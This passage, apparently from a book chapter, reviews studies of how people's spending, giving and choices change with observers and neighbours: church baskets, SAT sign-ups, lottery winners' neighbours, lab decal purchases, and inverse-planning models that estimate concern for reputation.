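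The researchers also tried to change self-image directly. They asked 405 people online to write about either something that had made them proud or the last film they had seen, and then to choose between shopping vouchers. Of those who wrote about a film, 15 percent preferred a $400 Armani voucher to a $500 voucher for Old Navy, a much cheaper chain, compared with 7 percent of those who wrote about something they were proud of. People who already feel good about themselves may have less need to impress others, or they may have less need of a luxury brand to feel good about themselves. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires laboratory experiments like those described in the next section.

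### Bags and baskets

*Anonymity in giving in a natural context* (Soetevent, 2005) describes an experiment that made giving more visible in 30 Dutch Baptist churches. Most of the churches took two collections at each service, the first for the church itself and the second for a cause that changed weekly and was usually outside the parish. They normally used closed bags, but for 29 weeks Soetevent randomly assigned each collection to a bag or an open basket. With a basket, people could see what their immediate neighbours gave and how much money was already there.

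At first, baskets raised the second church collection by about 10 percent but made no detectable difference to the first one. This effect, in a setting where neighbours only glimpse the coin, is fairly small compared with the one Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found in *Anonymity, Reciprocity, and Conformity*. Visitors to a national park in Costa Rica gave 25 percent more in front of the person asking for money than in private.

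Three of the churches also recorded which coins people gave. When they used baskets, the share of 2-euro coins in the total rose by 15 to 31 percent, and small change became rarer. One of these churches had counted coins only for the first collection, for which baskets generally brought in no extra money, and its members switched to larger coins too. Soetevent suggests that they wanted their gifts to look bigger without giving more. An observer who looked only at the totals for that collection would have seen no sign of an image motive.

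But a basket also shows churchgoers what others have given. On a given Sunday, many of them may know little about the charity, and a basket full of 2-euro coins suggests that others think it deserves support. Anyone who does know the charity has a reason to give generously where others can see, to encourage them to give too. Baskets could therefore raise giving even if nobody cared about their reputation.

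If information were the cause, open baskets should raise giving to unfamiliar causes but not to the church's own funds, whose value every member knows. Soetevent found this pattern, but concern for image could produce it too. Most members support their church by bank transfer, which gives them an excuse for putting little in the basket, but they have no such excuse when the money goes to an outside charity. His experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but a church could do so by using closed bags and announcing the running total, which would give people much of the same information without exposing anyone's gift.

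The extra giving also faded. By weeks 19 to 24 it had disappeared, and in the last few weeks it was only about 2 percent. Perhaps people stopped looking at what their neighbours gave, or perhaps they learned that nobody minded a small coin. The later figures are more useful for planning next year's collections, but the early ones may be more useful for studying how people react when they feel watched. On X the effect could instead grow over time, because users who hadn't heard about private likes couldn't react in the first few weeks. A single average would hide either pattern, so researchers should report the effect week by week.

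The bags may not have been entirely private either. In the one church with earlier records, people gave larger coins during the experiment than in the two months before it, even when they used bags. Soetevent thinks they were partly aware that the university was watching, although euro coins were also new that winter. One treasurer reported that some members asked why the university was interfering in their affairs.

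### Course sign-ups in front of classmates

The churches' baskets encouraged people to give, but an action that impresses one audience can embarrass a person in front of another. In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, Bursztyn and Jensen (2015) offered 825 students in four Los Angeles high schools a free online course for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each sign-up form promised to keep the student's decision private from everyone, either "including" or "except" the other students in the room. The forms were otherwise identical, and students received one or the other effectively at random.

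In ordinary classes, 72 percent of students signed up when the form promised privacy from their classmates, and 61 percent when it didn't. The drop was 20 points among students who said being popular was important. Among the others it was 4 points, which could easily be chance. A school that offered the course publicly would underestimate how many students wanted it. In honors classes, 92 percent signed up privately and 93 percent publicly.

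Students choose whether to take honors classes, and one who enjoys being seen to work hard may choose them partly for the company. A simple comparison of honors and non-honors classes therefore mixes the effect of the audience with differences between the students who chose each kind, so it can't establish that honors students don't care what their classmates think. The students differed even when their forms were private. All of those who took only honors classes signed up, compared with 65 percent of those who took none.

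Bursztyn and Jensen dealt with this by looking at 343 students who took both ordinary and honors classes. The time of the researchers' visit determined which kind of class each student was in. With the private form, about 85 percent signed up in either setting. The public form lowered sign-ups by about 15 percentage points in ordinary classes and raised them by about 8 points in honors classes, though the evidence for the rise is weaker. If the researchers had combined the two settings, they would have found an average drop of only about 4 points and might have concluded that classmates had little influence on these students.

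People also choose their audiences in places where researchers can't arrange a well-timed visit. Chuai and colleagues point out that some users of X keep a second account, under another name, for posts they wouldn't want to endorse openly. These users already had a way to avoid being judged before X hid their likes, so the change gave them little reason to behave differently. Their behaviour would therefore suggest they don't care about their reputations, even though they may care more than most people.

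Bursztyn and Jensen found a similar fear of looking studious in data from more than 100 high schools, where students who had done badly in English or maths practised on a computer system. In September 2011 the company that ran the system began displaying the names of the top three scorers, hoping to motivate everyone. The average number of correct answers per day fell by 24 percent. It fell by 40 percent among the quarter of students who had been doing best, mostly because they attempted fewer questions, and rose slightly among the quarter who had been doing worst. The best students cut back at home as well as in class. An observer unaware of the leaderboard would have thought they were losing interest in the subject.

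The company made the change everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Bursztyn and Jensen therefore repeated the calculation for 218 other dates, as though the change had happened then, and none showed as large a shift among the best students. The leaderboard also showed students their own rank, and some may have relaxed when they learned they were ahead. The researchers think this unlikely, because scores fell on the first day, but they don't rule it out.

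Being watched may have the same effect on two groups that admire different things. *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen, 2019) reports an experiment that offered SAT preparation in two very different school settings. Peer pressure reduced sign-ups by almost the same amount in both, but for different reasons. In the paper's model, students at some schools look down on effort, so a student may avoid the course because she doesn't want to be seen working. At other schools, students admire ability, so she may be happy to be seen working but afraid that a poor score will make her look less clever. To reduce the pressure, a school of the first kind would have to hide who had signed up, while a school of the second kind might only need to keep the scores private.

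## Measuring competition with neighbours and peers

An observer can reveal an image motive by changing who is watching, but a rank motive can persist even when nobody is watching. To detect a rank motive, the observer has to change the neighbours' circumstances. Suppose everyone on a street except one woman gets a pay rise. Her income, her needs and the price of cars stay the same, yet she trades in her car for a better one. Her neighbours' pay rises must have prompted her somehow, and rivalry is the most obvious explanation.

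Someone who keeps her old car after a neighbour buys a new one may still mind the purchase. In the earlier example of two neighbours and one kind of car, neither had any reason to react to the other's purchase, although it left each of them worse off. So a reaction is evidence that people care what their neighbours buy, but the lack of one doesn't rule out rivalry.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski observed in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) that people in the same group tend to behave alike. On most streets, this has ordinary explanations. Car lovers choose houses with garages and so end up living next to other car lovers, which economists call sorting. Neighbours also share shocks. If the local factory pays a bonus, half the street may buy cars even if nobody cares what the others drive.

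Even without sorting or shared shocks, an observer faces what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the reflection problem. The name refers to a person and his mirror image, which move together, so someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which was moving the other. Each neighbour likewise influences the street's average and may be influenced by it.

A simple model shows the difficulty:

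spending = a + γ × own income + β × neighbours' average spending + δ × neighbours' average income

Here γ is the effect of a person's own income, and β is her reaction to what the neighbours buy. The last term covers anything else that comes with living among richer people, such as safer parking. On a large street, averaging the equation over all the residents gives

average spending = (a + (γ + δ) × average income) / (1 − β)

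Average spending therefore depends only on average income, so an observer who knows average income learns nothing new from average spending. He can estimate only γ and the combined effect of the neighbours' income, which is (βγ + δ)/(1 − β). Suppose he finds that both are 0.1. Two accounts then fit every street equally well. People may match half of any change in their neighbours' spending, so that β is 0.5 and δ is 0, or they may ignore their neighbours' cars completely, so that β is 0, and δ is 0.1 because of the parking.

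The observer also has to know whom people compare themselves with. Manski showed that without this information, the observer can't infer anything about the group's influence. Even knowing the group may not be enough. If people compared themselves only with others on exactly their own income, the group's average income would always equal the person's own, and no data could separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

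### Visible spending in household surveys

Researchers can look for status motives without tracing who influences whom by comparing spending on goods that others can see with spending on goods they can't. In 2009 the economists Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov reported that Black and Hispanic households in the United States spend more on visible goods, such as clothing, jewellery and cars, than otherwise similar White households. They explained the difference as signalling. Strangers can't see a person's income, so they guess it partly from the group the person seems to belong to, and someone from a poorer group has to show more to be taken for well off. If so, people should spend less on visible goods where their own group is richer, and the economists found this within each racial group when they compared American states.

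People who wanted to keep up with their group would spend more when their peers were richer, so the result favours an image motive over a rank motive, at least for this reference group. In 2016, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found the opposite pattern for a different reference group, the richest people in a household's state. Where those people earned more, households that weren't rich spent a larger share of their budgets on visible goods. Both findings could be right if people want to avoid looking poor to strangers and also want to live a little more like the rich.

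Sorting and shared shocks could affect either comparison. States differ in prices, shops and how much people need a car. Someone who expects shop staff to treat her badly may also dress well to be left alone, which is a concern about image but not really a wish to look rich.

In 2011, Ori Heffetz used income elasticities instead. A good's income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1 percent. He used a survey to rank kinds of spending by how noticeable they are to others, and found that the ranking could predict up to a third of the variation in elasticities. We would expect this if people used extra income to show that they had it. But heating and basic groceries are both necessary and hard for outsiders to see, while jewellery is neither, so people would pay for heating first even if they didn't care about status.

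### Neighbours of lottery winners

A lottery solves several of these problems, because it makes one household richer at random without changing the others' incomes. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and gives cash and a new BMW to participants who live there. In *The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) looked at people who hadn't entered. Those who lived next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than those who didn't. In an earlier draft, quoted on Blattman's blog, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by close to 7 percentage points and made its main car half a year newer on average.

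Most of the winners had sold their BMWs by then. One of Blattman's readers wondered whether the neighbours had simply bought them cheaply, in which case the purchases would reflect a good price rather than rivalry. A winner who buys a new car may also sell her old one to a neighbour. Sharing would instead reduce neighbours' purchases, because someone who can borrow a winner's car has less need of her own.

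Neighbours may also learn from each other. A winner who has just visited five showrooms can tell them which dealer gives discounts. A study of car purchases in Finland, *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption*, found that people's purchases were strongly influenced by those of their neighbours, especially recent purchases by the nearest ones. It found little sign of envy or an urge to conform, and concluded that neighbours were probably sharing information. One way to distinguish shared information from status competition would be to check whether sales of other makes also rise. Praise for a BMW should mostly increase sales of BMWs, while someone who only wants to keep up with a neighbour would be just as happy with a Mercedes.

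### Bankruptcies near Canadian winners

Rivalry between neighbours would be more serious if it bankrupted people. In *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2018) studied 7,377 lottery wins in one Canadian province, where a typical postcode contains only 13 households. Streets with a winner may have more gamblers than other streets, so they compared large wins with small ones, because the size of the prize is random among winners.

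A prize equal to the median annual income, about C$29,000, led to 0.03 more bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours over roughly the next three years. The average postcode had 0.455 in that time, so this was a rise of 6.6 percent. Over six years the rise was 14 percent. The size of the prize had no detectable effect on bankruptcies before the win, or on bankruptcies among households slightly further away, in the rest of an area of about 200 homes.

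Agarwal and colleagues then examined what the bankrupt neighbours owned. For those who filed in the first three years, a 1 percent larger prize went with a house worth 0.27 percent more and a car worth 0.21 percent more. They found no clear effect on furniture or recreational equipment, which neighbours are less likely to see. They take this difference as a sign of conspicuous consumption.

Easier credit could produce the same list. Houses and cars are visible, but lenders also accept them as security, while few banks will lend against furniture. Consistent with this, larger prizes raised the neighbours' secured debt but not their unsecured debt. A house can also gain value because the winner next door has renovated hers. Renovation can't explain the spending on cars, although car loans can. A better test would compare goods that are equally good as security and differ only in how many people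 see them.

The evidence on lending is mixed. After a large win, credit card limits in the postcode rose in each of the first three years, while balances rose clearly in only one. Agarwal and colleagues treat limits as a measure of what banks will lend and balances as a measure of what people want to borrow, so the rise in limits suggests that banks became more willing to lend. However, these credit records include the winner, who may have become a more attractive customer. The extra bankruptcies occurred only where there was no bank branch nearby. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that where there was a branch, bankers heard about the wins and lent more carefully.

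Bankrupt neighbours of big winners also held more shares and other risky securities. They may have been gambling to catch up, or they may have been acting on investment tips from the winner.

### How large is the reference group?

Gulbrandsen (2023), in *Peer Effects and Debt Accumulation*, used Norwegian tax records, which show each household's debts, to study lottery winners' neighbours separately from the winners. These households lived up to ten houses from a winner, on streets with only one win. On average, each took on extra debt equal to 2.6 percent of the prize and still had more debt up to five years later. Their incomes and savings hardly changed, so they seem to have borrowed to spend.

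The effect was clear among long-term residents of the street and smaller, or absent, among newcomers. It also tended to be larger for households of the same type as the winner's. Ignorance of finance doesn't seem to explain it, since better-educated households and those that owned shares borrowed more than others. Gulbrandsen leaves open whether people were showing off or learning from the winner. Both explanations fit the stronger effect among long-term residents, who talk to their neighbours more and also compare themselves with them more.

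Whether 2.6 percent is a strong reaction depends on the size of the reference group. Winners spend about 45 percent of their prize in the first year, so each neighbour's extra debt is about 6 percent of what the winner spends. Suppose a household compares itself with the average of ten neighbours. If the winner spends an extra 100 kroner, that average rises by 10 kroner, and the household's 6 kroner of extra debt is a little over half of the rise. If it compares itself with twenty neighbours, the average rises by only 5 kroner, and the same debt is larger than the rise. The lottery avoids Manski's reflection problem, but the observer still needs the other information Manski calls for, which is who belongs to the group.

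Studies of larger areas can produce different results. Bricker, Krimmel and Ramcharan (2020), in *Signaling Status*, relate American households' borrowing and spending to their income rank within a census tract of about 4,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues read an earlier version of this work as evidence that the rich try to keep ahead, rather than that the poor try to keep up. They also cite Coibion and colleagues, who found that poorer people in unequal areas get less credit than poorer people elsewhere, and who see this as evidence against the idea that people borrow to keep up. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the areas in that research, some of them whole states, are far too large to count as neighbourhoods. This is reasonable, particularly as their own effect disappeared a few streets away, but the same objection applies equally to studies that find rivalry across a whole state.

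### Buying worthless decals

In the laboratory, researchers can choose the reference group and use a good with no practical value. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, had 224 participants at the University of Essex buy digital decals of the laboratory's logo. The decals disappeared at the end of each round. Nobody could learn anything useful from another person's decals, share them or borrow against them, so they were about as purely positional as a good can be.

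Each participant chose a computer-generated username, such as offendedBoa4, and joined a group of four that stayed together throughout. In every round, participants had a minute to drag sliders to the middle of a screen, and earned one token for each success. They could exchange each token for 50 pence or one decal. After choosing how many decals to buy, they saw a table of the group's purchases, which included usernames in half of the sessions and was anonymous in the other half. Freer and colleagues call the treatment with usernames Veblen, after the economist who wrote about conspicuous consumption, and the anonymous one Jones, after the neighbours people try to keep up with.

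Participants played ten rounds of this, then five in which they could revise their purchases after seeing everyone else's. The computer then carried out one randomly chosen person's revision. At the end it picked one round and paid participants the tokens they hadn't spent in it.

In the first ten rounds, participants bought decals 31 percent of the time, giving up real money each time. Some did so even when the purchases were anonymous. They may have cared about rank even without an audience, but the instructions told participants that they would "collect decorative objects called decals, and will compare collections", so some may reasonably have decided that collecting was the point. Others may just have been bored.

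Showing usernames raised spending by an estimated 0.94 tokens per round, but the margin of error was about 1.5 tokens either way, so the difference was not statistically significant. The gap did widen significantly, from about half a token in the first five rounds to 1.35 in the next five, because spending fell faster when purchases were anonymous. Freer and colleagues conclude that being seen increases conspicuous consumption, but the evidence better supports the narrower claim that it keeps up spending that would otherwise fade. They acknowledge that spending may also have held up because seeing the same usernames every round reminds people that they are still with the same group.

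The chance to revise had a much larger effect. The share of participants buying decals rose from 27 percent in round 10 to 73 percent in round 11, before anyone had revised a decision. Participants can't have been responding to that round's purchases, because they hadn't seen them yet. The new instructions may have made them think harder about comparison, or a fresh start may have renewed their interest. The size of the jump surprised Freer and colleagues, who mark the paper as preliminary and call for replications with different wording.

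### Seven models of social comparison

Freer and colleagues used the decals to compare seven accounts of how people judge themselves against others. In each account, a participant's total is the money she keeps plus a term for how her purchases compare with the group's. An extra decal always costs one token, so she buys it only if it raises the comparison term by at least that much.

| Model | What matters about the comparison | What she buys |
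|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Own decals minus a multiple of the others' average | Any amount, all equally good |
| Conformity | Distance from the average, in either direction, is bad | Slightly less than the average |
| Rank | Only her place in the order | One more than the person she wants to beat |
| Mean envy-pride | Distance above or below the average | Exactly the average |
| Peerwise envy-pride | Distance above or below each person | Enough to reach a certain place in the order |
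| S-shaped mean envy-pride | As for mean envy-pride, but each further token matters less | Nothing, or at least the average |
| S-shaped peerwise envy-pride | As for peerwise envy-pride, but each further token matters less | An amount that follows the others' purchases and falls if they spread out |

For the two envy-pride models without an S-shape, the last column assumes that falling one token behind hurts by more than a token's worth, and getting one token ahead pleases by less. The S-shaped models borrow from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses. If x is the number of tokens by which she is ahead, its value is

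V(x) = 1 − exp(−p × x) when she is ahead, and V(x) = −1 + exp(e × x) when she is behind

The weight on envy, e, is larger than the weight on pride, p, so losing by one token hurts more than winning by one pleases. But someone who is already 15 tokens behind hardly notices falling one more behind.

The simple average model can't be tested this way because the others' purchases make a participant worse off without changing what she should do, as with the two neighbours and their cars. The rank model makes the sharpest prediction, but the data fit it poorly. If only the order matters, a participant who wants to beat someone with 9 decals should buy 10, because an eleventh adds nothing. Only about a third of buyers spent this efficiently. When people made revisions that changed the amount of waste, they increased it 28 times and reduced it 20 times.

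Conformity and mean envy-pride both imply that purchases will bunch together over time, but the purchases didn't. The S-shaped mean model implies that nobody who buys decals will buy fewer than the average, but about half of buyers did. That leaves the two peerwise models, which differ over what happens when the others' purchases become more spread out around the same average. In the model without the S-shape, a participant should buy more if envy outweighs pride, and in the model with it she should buy less.

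To decide between them, Freer and colleagues ran a regression on 410 final purchases from the last five rounds, leaving out people who spent nothing or everything. When the others' average was one token higher, a participant bought 1.44 more decals. Among those who bought more than three decals, the figure was 0.94, which Freer and colleagues describe as roughly one-for-one. To measure spread, they added up the purchases of everyone who had bought more than the participant and divided by three. With the average held constant, each extra token on this measure went with 1.53 fewer decals. They conclude that the S-shaped peerwise model fits best.

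The regression has a serious weakness, because the measure of spread depends on the participant's own choice. Someone who buys a lot has few people above her, which is enough to make her measure low. If four people ignored one another and each bought a random number of decals, with every amount up to some limit equally likely, the same regression would give coefficients of about 1.25 for the average and −1.25 for the spread. Participants could revise their purchases, but most didn't, so the amount being explained is usually the same amount that determined the measure. The main result therefore can't show that people responded to each other.

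An appendix to the paper has a better test. It uses only the 63 purchases that people actively revised, and measures spread by the gap between the largest and smallest of the others' purchases. A one-token rise in the average was associated with 0.76 more decals, with a margin of error of about 0.45, which is compatible with a one-for-one response. The effect of spread remained negative but was not statistically significant at the 5% level. So there is fair evidence that people follow their group's average and only weak evidence for the S-shape. Even the first result may partly reflect participants' own influence on the others' purchases, because each participant had by then spent at least ten rounds influencing the people she was responding to.

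### What the choice of model does to private value

Freer and colleagues chose an object with almost no private value, so they could treat all the spending on it as social. A car also has private value, so the observer has to subtract the social part of the spending, and the models differ on how large that part is.

Suppose a woman's three neighbours have spent £4,000, £9,000 and £14,000 on their cars, and she has spent £12,000. If she could have spent any amount, she stopped when another pound on the car was worth exactly a pound to her. The private value of the last pound is therefore £1 minus the value it added through comparison with her neighbours. The table uses invented weights of 0.9 for envy and 0.3 for pride, and its conformity model assumes a mild dislike of standing out.

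| Model | Added by comparison | Private value of the last pound |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| Rank | 0 | 1.00 |
| S-shaped peerwise envy-pride | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean envy-pride | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Peerwise envy-pride | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the rank model, she overtook the second neighbour at just over £9,000 and would need to spend more than £14,000 to overtake the third. The last pound she spent did not change her rank, so under this model she must have spent it for the car itself. If she had stopped just above £9,000, she could, under the same model, have privately wanted a much cheaper car and bought this one only to overtake her neighbour. In the mean envy-pride model, every pound above the average of £9,000 adds a little pride. In the peerwise model without the S-shape, each of those pounds also reduces her envy of the neighbour with the £14,000 car, so comparison explains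 more of her spending.

All of these models fit the purchase she made, but they predict different purchases if she moves to a farmhouse with no neighbours. The conformity model predicts that she will buy a more expensive car than before, because conforming to her neighbours had kept her spending down. The rank model predicts that she will spend the same £12,000, and the envy-pride models predict that she will spend less.

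Knowing how strongly she responds to her neighbours helps only up to a point. Take a version of the conformity model in which she compromises between the amount she would choose alone and her neighbours' average:

spending = (1 − β) × private choice + β × neighbours' average

Rearranging gives

private choice = (spending − β × neighbours' average) / (1 − β)

If β is 0.25, she would have spent £13,000 alone; if it is 0.5, £15,000; and if it is 0.76, the figure from the revised decal purchases, £21,500. When β is this high, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. If she responds one-for-one, the formula divides by zero, because her spending follows her neighbours' and contains no information about what she would choose alone. People probably respond less strongly when they buy cars than when they buy decals, because they also need a car to get to work.

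## Fitting a model that includes concern for reputation

An observer who can't change who is watching can instead model how a person chooses and look for the weights on her goals that best fit her behaviour. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, which means using a model of how people plan to work back from their actions to their beliefs and desires. Reputation complicates the model because a person who cares what others think has to predict what they will conclude from each thing she might do, and the observer has to model those predictions too.

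He starts with a formula for the worth of each action, including a term for reputation. He then works out what the audience would believe after seeing each action. The softmax rule turns these worths into a probability for every action, given any set of weights. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices he has seen gives the likelihood:

L(weights) = P(choice 1 | weights) × P(choice 2 | weights) × P(choice 3 | weights) × …

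He chooses the weights that make L as large as possible. To test them, he can predict what the person will do when nobody is watching. The reputation term is then the same for every action and drops out, so his prediction depends only on the other weights. If he has mistaken a wish to look kind for kindness, he will predict that she acts more kindly than she does.

### A favour on the way to work

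In *Taking others for granted* (2025), Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg tried this with a simple game. Each participant played a traveller on the way to a work meeting. A cartoon character had asked the traveller to deliver something, such as a letter, to a friend in another village. The long road passed through that village, so the character would know that the letter had arrived. The short road didn't, so she would know that it hadn't. On the middle road the traveller could deliver the letter or not, and she couldn't tell which. For the model, the researchers gave each choice a reward:

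| Choice | Reward to the traveller | Reward to the character |
|---|---|---|
| Long road, delivers | 0 | 4 |
| Middle road, delivers | 1 | 4 |
| Middle road, doesn't deliver | 2 | 0 |
| Short road, doesn't deliver | 3 | 0 |

The worth of a choice to the traveller is

U(a) = α × own reward + β × character's reward + δ × presentation

Here α measures self-interest, β measures care for the other person, and δ measures how much the traveller wants to be seen in a certain way. In the terms used earlier, α and β make up private value and δ is an image weight. The model has no term for rank.

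Presentation depends on two sets of probabilities. One is what the character will believe about the traveller's β after seeing which road he took, and the other is what he would like her to believe. The model measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

presentation = −Σ p(β) × log( p(β) / ρ(β) )

The sum is over the possible values of β, p is her belief, and ρ is the belief he wants her to hold. The divergence is zero when p and ρ match and grows as they differ more, so he does best when her belief is exactly the one he wants.

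On the middle road, delivering and not delivering look the same to the character, so a traveller who cared only about his image and punctuality would skip the delivery and arrive sooner. If he delivers anyway, he gives up 1 unit of his own reward to give her 4, and gets no credit for it.

### What the character concludes

The model allows three values of β: −1 for a hostile traveller, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a kind one. The character updates her belief by the rule

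new p(β) ∝ exp(β × reward to her) × old p(β)

Suppose she begins with a probability of 0.7 that he is hostile, 0.2 that he is neutral and 0.1 that he is kind, and he takes the middle road. She doesn't know whether he delivered the letter, so the model counts the act as worth 2 to her, halfway between 0 and 4. The three exponentials are 0.135, 1 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.095, 0.2 and 0.739. Dividing by the total of 1.034 gives about 0.09 for hostile, 0.19 for neutral and 0.71 for kind, so after one ambiguous trip she goes from thinking he is probably hostile to thinking he is probably kind.

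That is far too generous, because the rule omits the normaliser. The full softmax rule divides each exponential by the sum for all the available actions, and this sum also depends on β. A kind traveller would have been tempted by the long road, which helps her more, so choosing the middle road is weaker evidence of kindness than the rule without the normaliser implies. The next table shows the probability she assigns to him being kind, with and without the normaliser. The full rule assumes she believes he gives his own reward a weight of 1.

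| Road taken | Starts at 0.10, shortened rule | Starts at 0.10, full rule | Starts at 0.70, shortened rule | Starts at 0.70, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Short | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Under the shortened rule, openly ignoring her request doesn't change her opinion, because an act worth 0 to her multiplies every probability by exp(0) = 1. Under the full rule, a character who trusted him would lose about half her confidence.

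The omission can badly distort the estimate of δ. Suppose that when the character is away, a traveller takes the short road 1.65 times as often as he takes the middle road without delivering. The logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, so α is 0.5. When she is watching, he delivers by the middle road three times as often as he takes it without delivering. The logarithm of 3 is 1.1, so 4β − α is 1.1 and β is 0.4. When she starts out suspicious, he delivers by the long road as often as by the middle road. The long road's extra lateness counts 0.5 against it, so the road must improve his presentation by an amount worth 0.5 to him.

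Suppose he wants her to hold the probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Under the full rule, the long road brings her 0.46 closer to these than the middle road does, so δ is 0.5/0.46, or about 1.1. Under the shortened rule, the middle road already brings her very close, and the long road makes her surer of his kindness than he wants. The long road therefore leaves her 0.10 further from these probabilities than the middle road does, and δ is about −5. An observer using the shortened rule would conclude that the traveller strongly wants to be thought unkind.

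Both versions also assume a naive audience. The character tries to infer how much the traveller cares about her, but never considers that he might be showing off. Bénabou and Tirole's audiences do consider this and give less credit for a good deed. With a more sceptical audience, the traveller would gain less from the same favour, so it would take a larger δ to explain why he did it.

### How well the model fits

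Btesh and colleagues recruited 99 people online. In practice rounds, participants visited each character for five days and saw how her expression changed after each trip. They then made one trip in each of ten situations. The situations varied in whether the character was present and, if she was, whether she began trusting, neutral or distrustful and whether she changed her mind easily, rarely or never.

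Participants delivered the letter about 50 percent of the time when the character already trusted them, compared with 79 percent when she was neutral and 77 percent when she was distrustful. They also delivered it less often to characters who were unlikely to change their minds. Both results fit the model, since a good deed does little to improve a person's reputation with someone who already trusts them or is unlikely to change their mind.

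The first result could also be due to how the characters were programmed. They used the shortened rule, so a trusting character went on trusting a traveller who had openly let her down. Participants could have learned this in the practice rounds. Outside the game, neglecting a friend usually affects her opinion, so people may take real friends for granted less than these figures suggest.

The full model accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in choices (r² = 0.62). Removing the presentational term lowered r² to 0.25, and removing care for the other person lowered it to 0.54. So in this game, concern for appearances explained much more of the variation than kindness did. But the full model has more weights to adjust, so it would fit somewhat better than the simpler versions even if the extra term were irrelevant.

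The researchers also noticed that the estimated weights fell into two clusters, a split that the average obscures. The model fitted 49 participants well, with an r² of 0.76, and the other 50 poorly, with an r² of 0.22. The estimated weights therefore explain little about why half of the participants chose as they did.

When the character was absent, participants chose much quicker routes, averaging 1.92 instead of 2.87 on a scale from 1 (quickest) to 4 (slowest). The average didn't fall to 1, so some participants apparently cared about the delivery itself, or about what the researchers would think. This situation was one of the ten used to fit the model. Estimating the weights from the other nine and then predicting this one would have been a stricter test.

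Participants' choices had no real consequences either. Everyone received £4.50 whatever they chose, and the researchers told them so. The only penalty for a long detour was a cartoon of an angry boss, so α measures how seriously participants took an imaginary meeting. They may behave differently when a favour takes an hour of their own time.

### What audiences infer about game show players

An observer who wants to model reputation needs to know what real audiences conclude, including when they are wrong. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, using the game "Split or Steal" from a British television show. Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.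 A player can never earn less by stealing, yet about half the players on the show chose to split.

The model gives a player three private concerns: winning money, not ending up ahead of the other player and not ending up behind. It adds a reputational concern for each. The simulated player judges how a choice would affect his reputation by predicting what viewers would infer from it about his private concerns, and he cares more about his reputation when the pot is larger. Inverting the model gives an estimate, from a single choice, of how much weight the player put on each of the six concerns and whether he expected his opponent to split.

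People who read about the same choices made similar inferences. They thought a player who split cared less about money and more about seeming fair, and that a player who stole cared more about not looking easy to take advantage of.

This model describes what observers think, so it can't show what motivated the players. The observers judged invented games, which had no true motives to recover, and the model would have matched their judgements just as well if the observers' whole theory of human nature had been wrong. A single choice between two options also can't determine seven unknown quantities, so much of the answer has to come from the model's starting assumptions, which were also taken from observers' judgements.

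Observers' own assumptions were clearest when they learned what a player did for a living. They thought a software engineer who split was more worried about being taken advantage of than a city council member who made the same choice and was about to run for higher office. They may have been right, but they knew only the player's photograph, job and one choice. A machine that learned about motives from judgements like these would also learn people's stereotypes.

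An observer modelling an audience has to take stereotypes into account. A councillor deciding whether to split has to allow for viewers who will call it a campaign stunt, whether or not it is one. Houlihan and colleagues also asked observers to predict players' emotions, such as guilt and envy. The model's agreement with these predictions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.66 for a version in which players cared only about money. That version left out both fairness and reputation, so the comparison doesn't show how much reputation alone mattered to observers.

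### Letting people avoid the fundraiser

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) fitted a model to choices that cost people real money. They wanted to separate people who like giving from people who would rather not give but dislike saying no. Both may give $5 when a fundraiser knocks at the door.

Some households in the experiment found a flyer on the doorknob announcing when the fundraiser would come. Someone who enjoys giving has a reason to be home at that time, and someone who hates refusing has a reason to be out. People's choice of audience complicated earlier studies, but in this experiment it provides evidence about their motives.

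The flyer made households less likely to open the door. Some flyers had a box that people could tick to ask not to be disturbed, and these flyers also reduced giving. DellaVigna and colleagues reported in a 2009 draft that the drop was mostly in gifts under $10. In the published version, they estimated that saying no to the fundraiser's face cost people the equivalent of $3.80 for a charity in their own state and $1.40 for one outside it.

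An invented example shows why letting people opt out of a fundraiser's visit would remove small gifts rather than large ones. A woman gives $5 to a local charity, and knowing that she has helped is worth $2 to her. Giving leaves her $3 worse off, but refusing would leave her $3.80 worse off because of the social pressure, so she gives. If a flyer warns her of the visit, she will go to up to $3 worth of trouble to avoid it, so she will readily tick an opt-out box. Under the same pressure, she would give $20 only if the gift itself were worth at least $16.20 to her. An observer who saw only the $5 gift would wrongly conclude that the visit had left her better off.

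DellaVigna and colleagues calculated that their campaigns left the people they visited worse off on average. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), they suggested giving households a chance to opt out. They expected their results to apply to telephone appeals and charity auctions too, but less to letters, which are easier to ignore.

The $3.80 reflects other motives besides concern for image. Some people probably worry about what the fundraiser will think of them, but others may hate disappointing anyone, or feel guilty when reminded of the cause. Someone who hides in the kitchen avoids all of these. The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to knock on someone's door, because any of these motives would make them glad to avoid the visit.

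### When the model of the person is wrong

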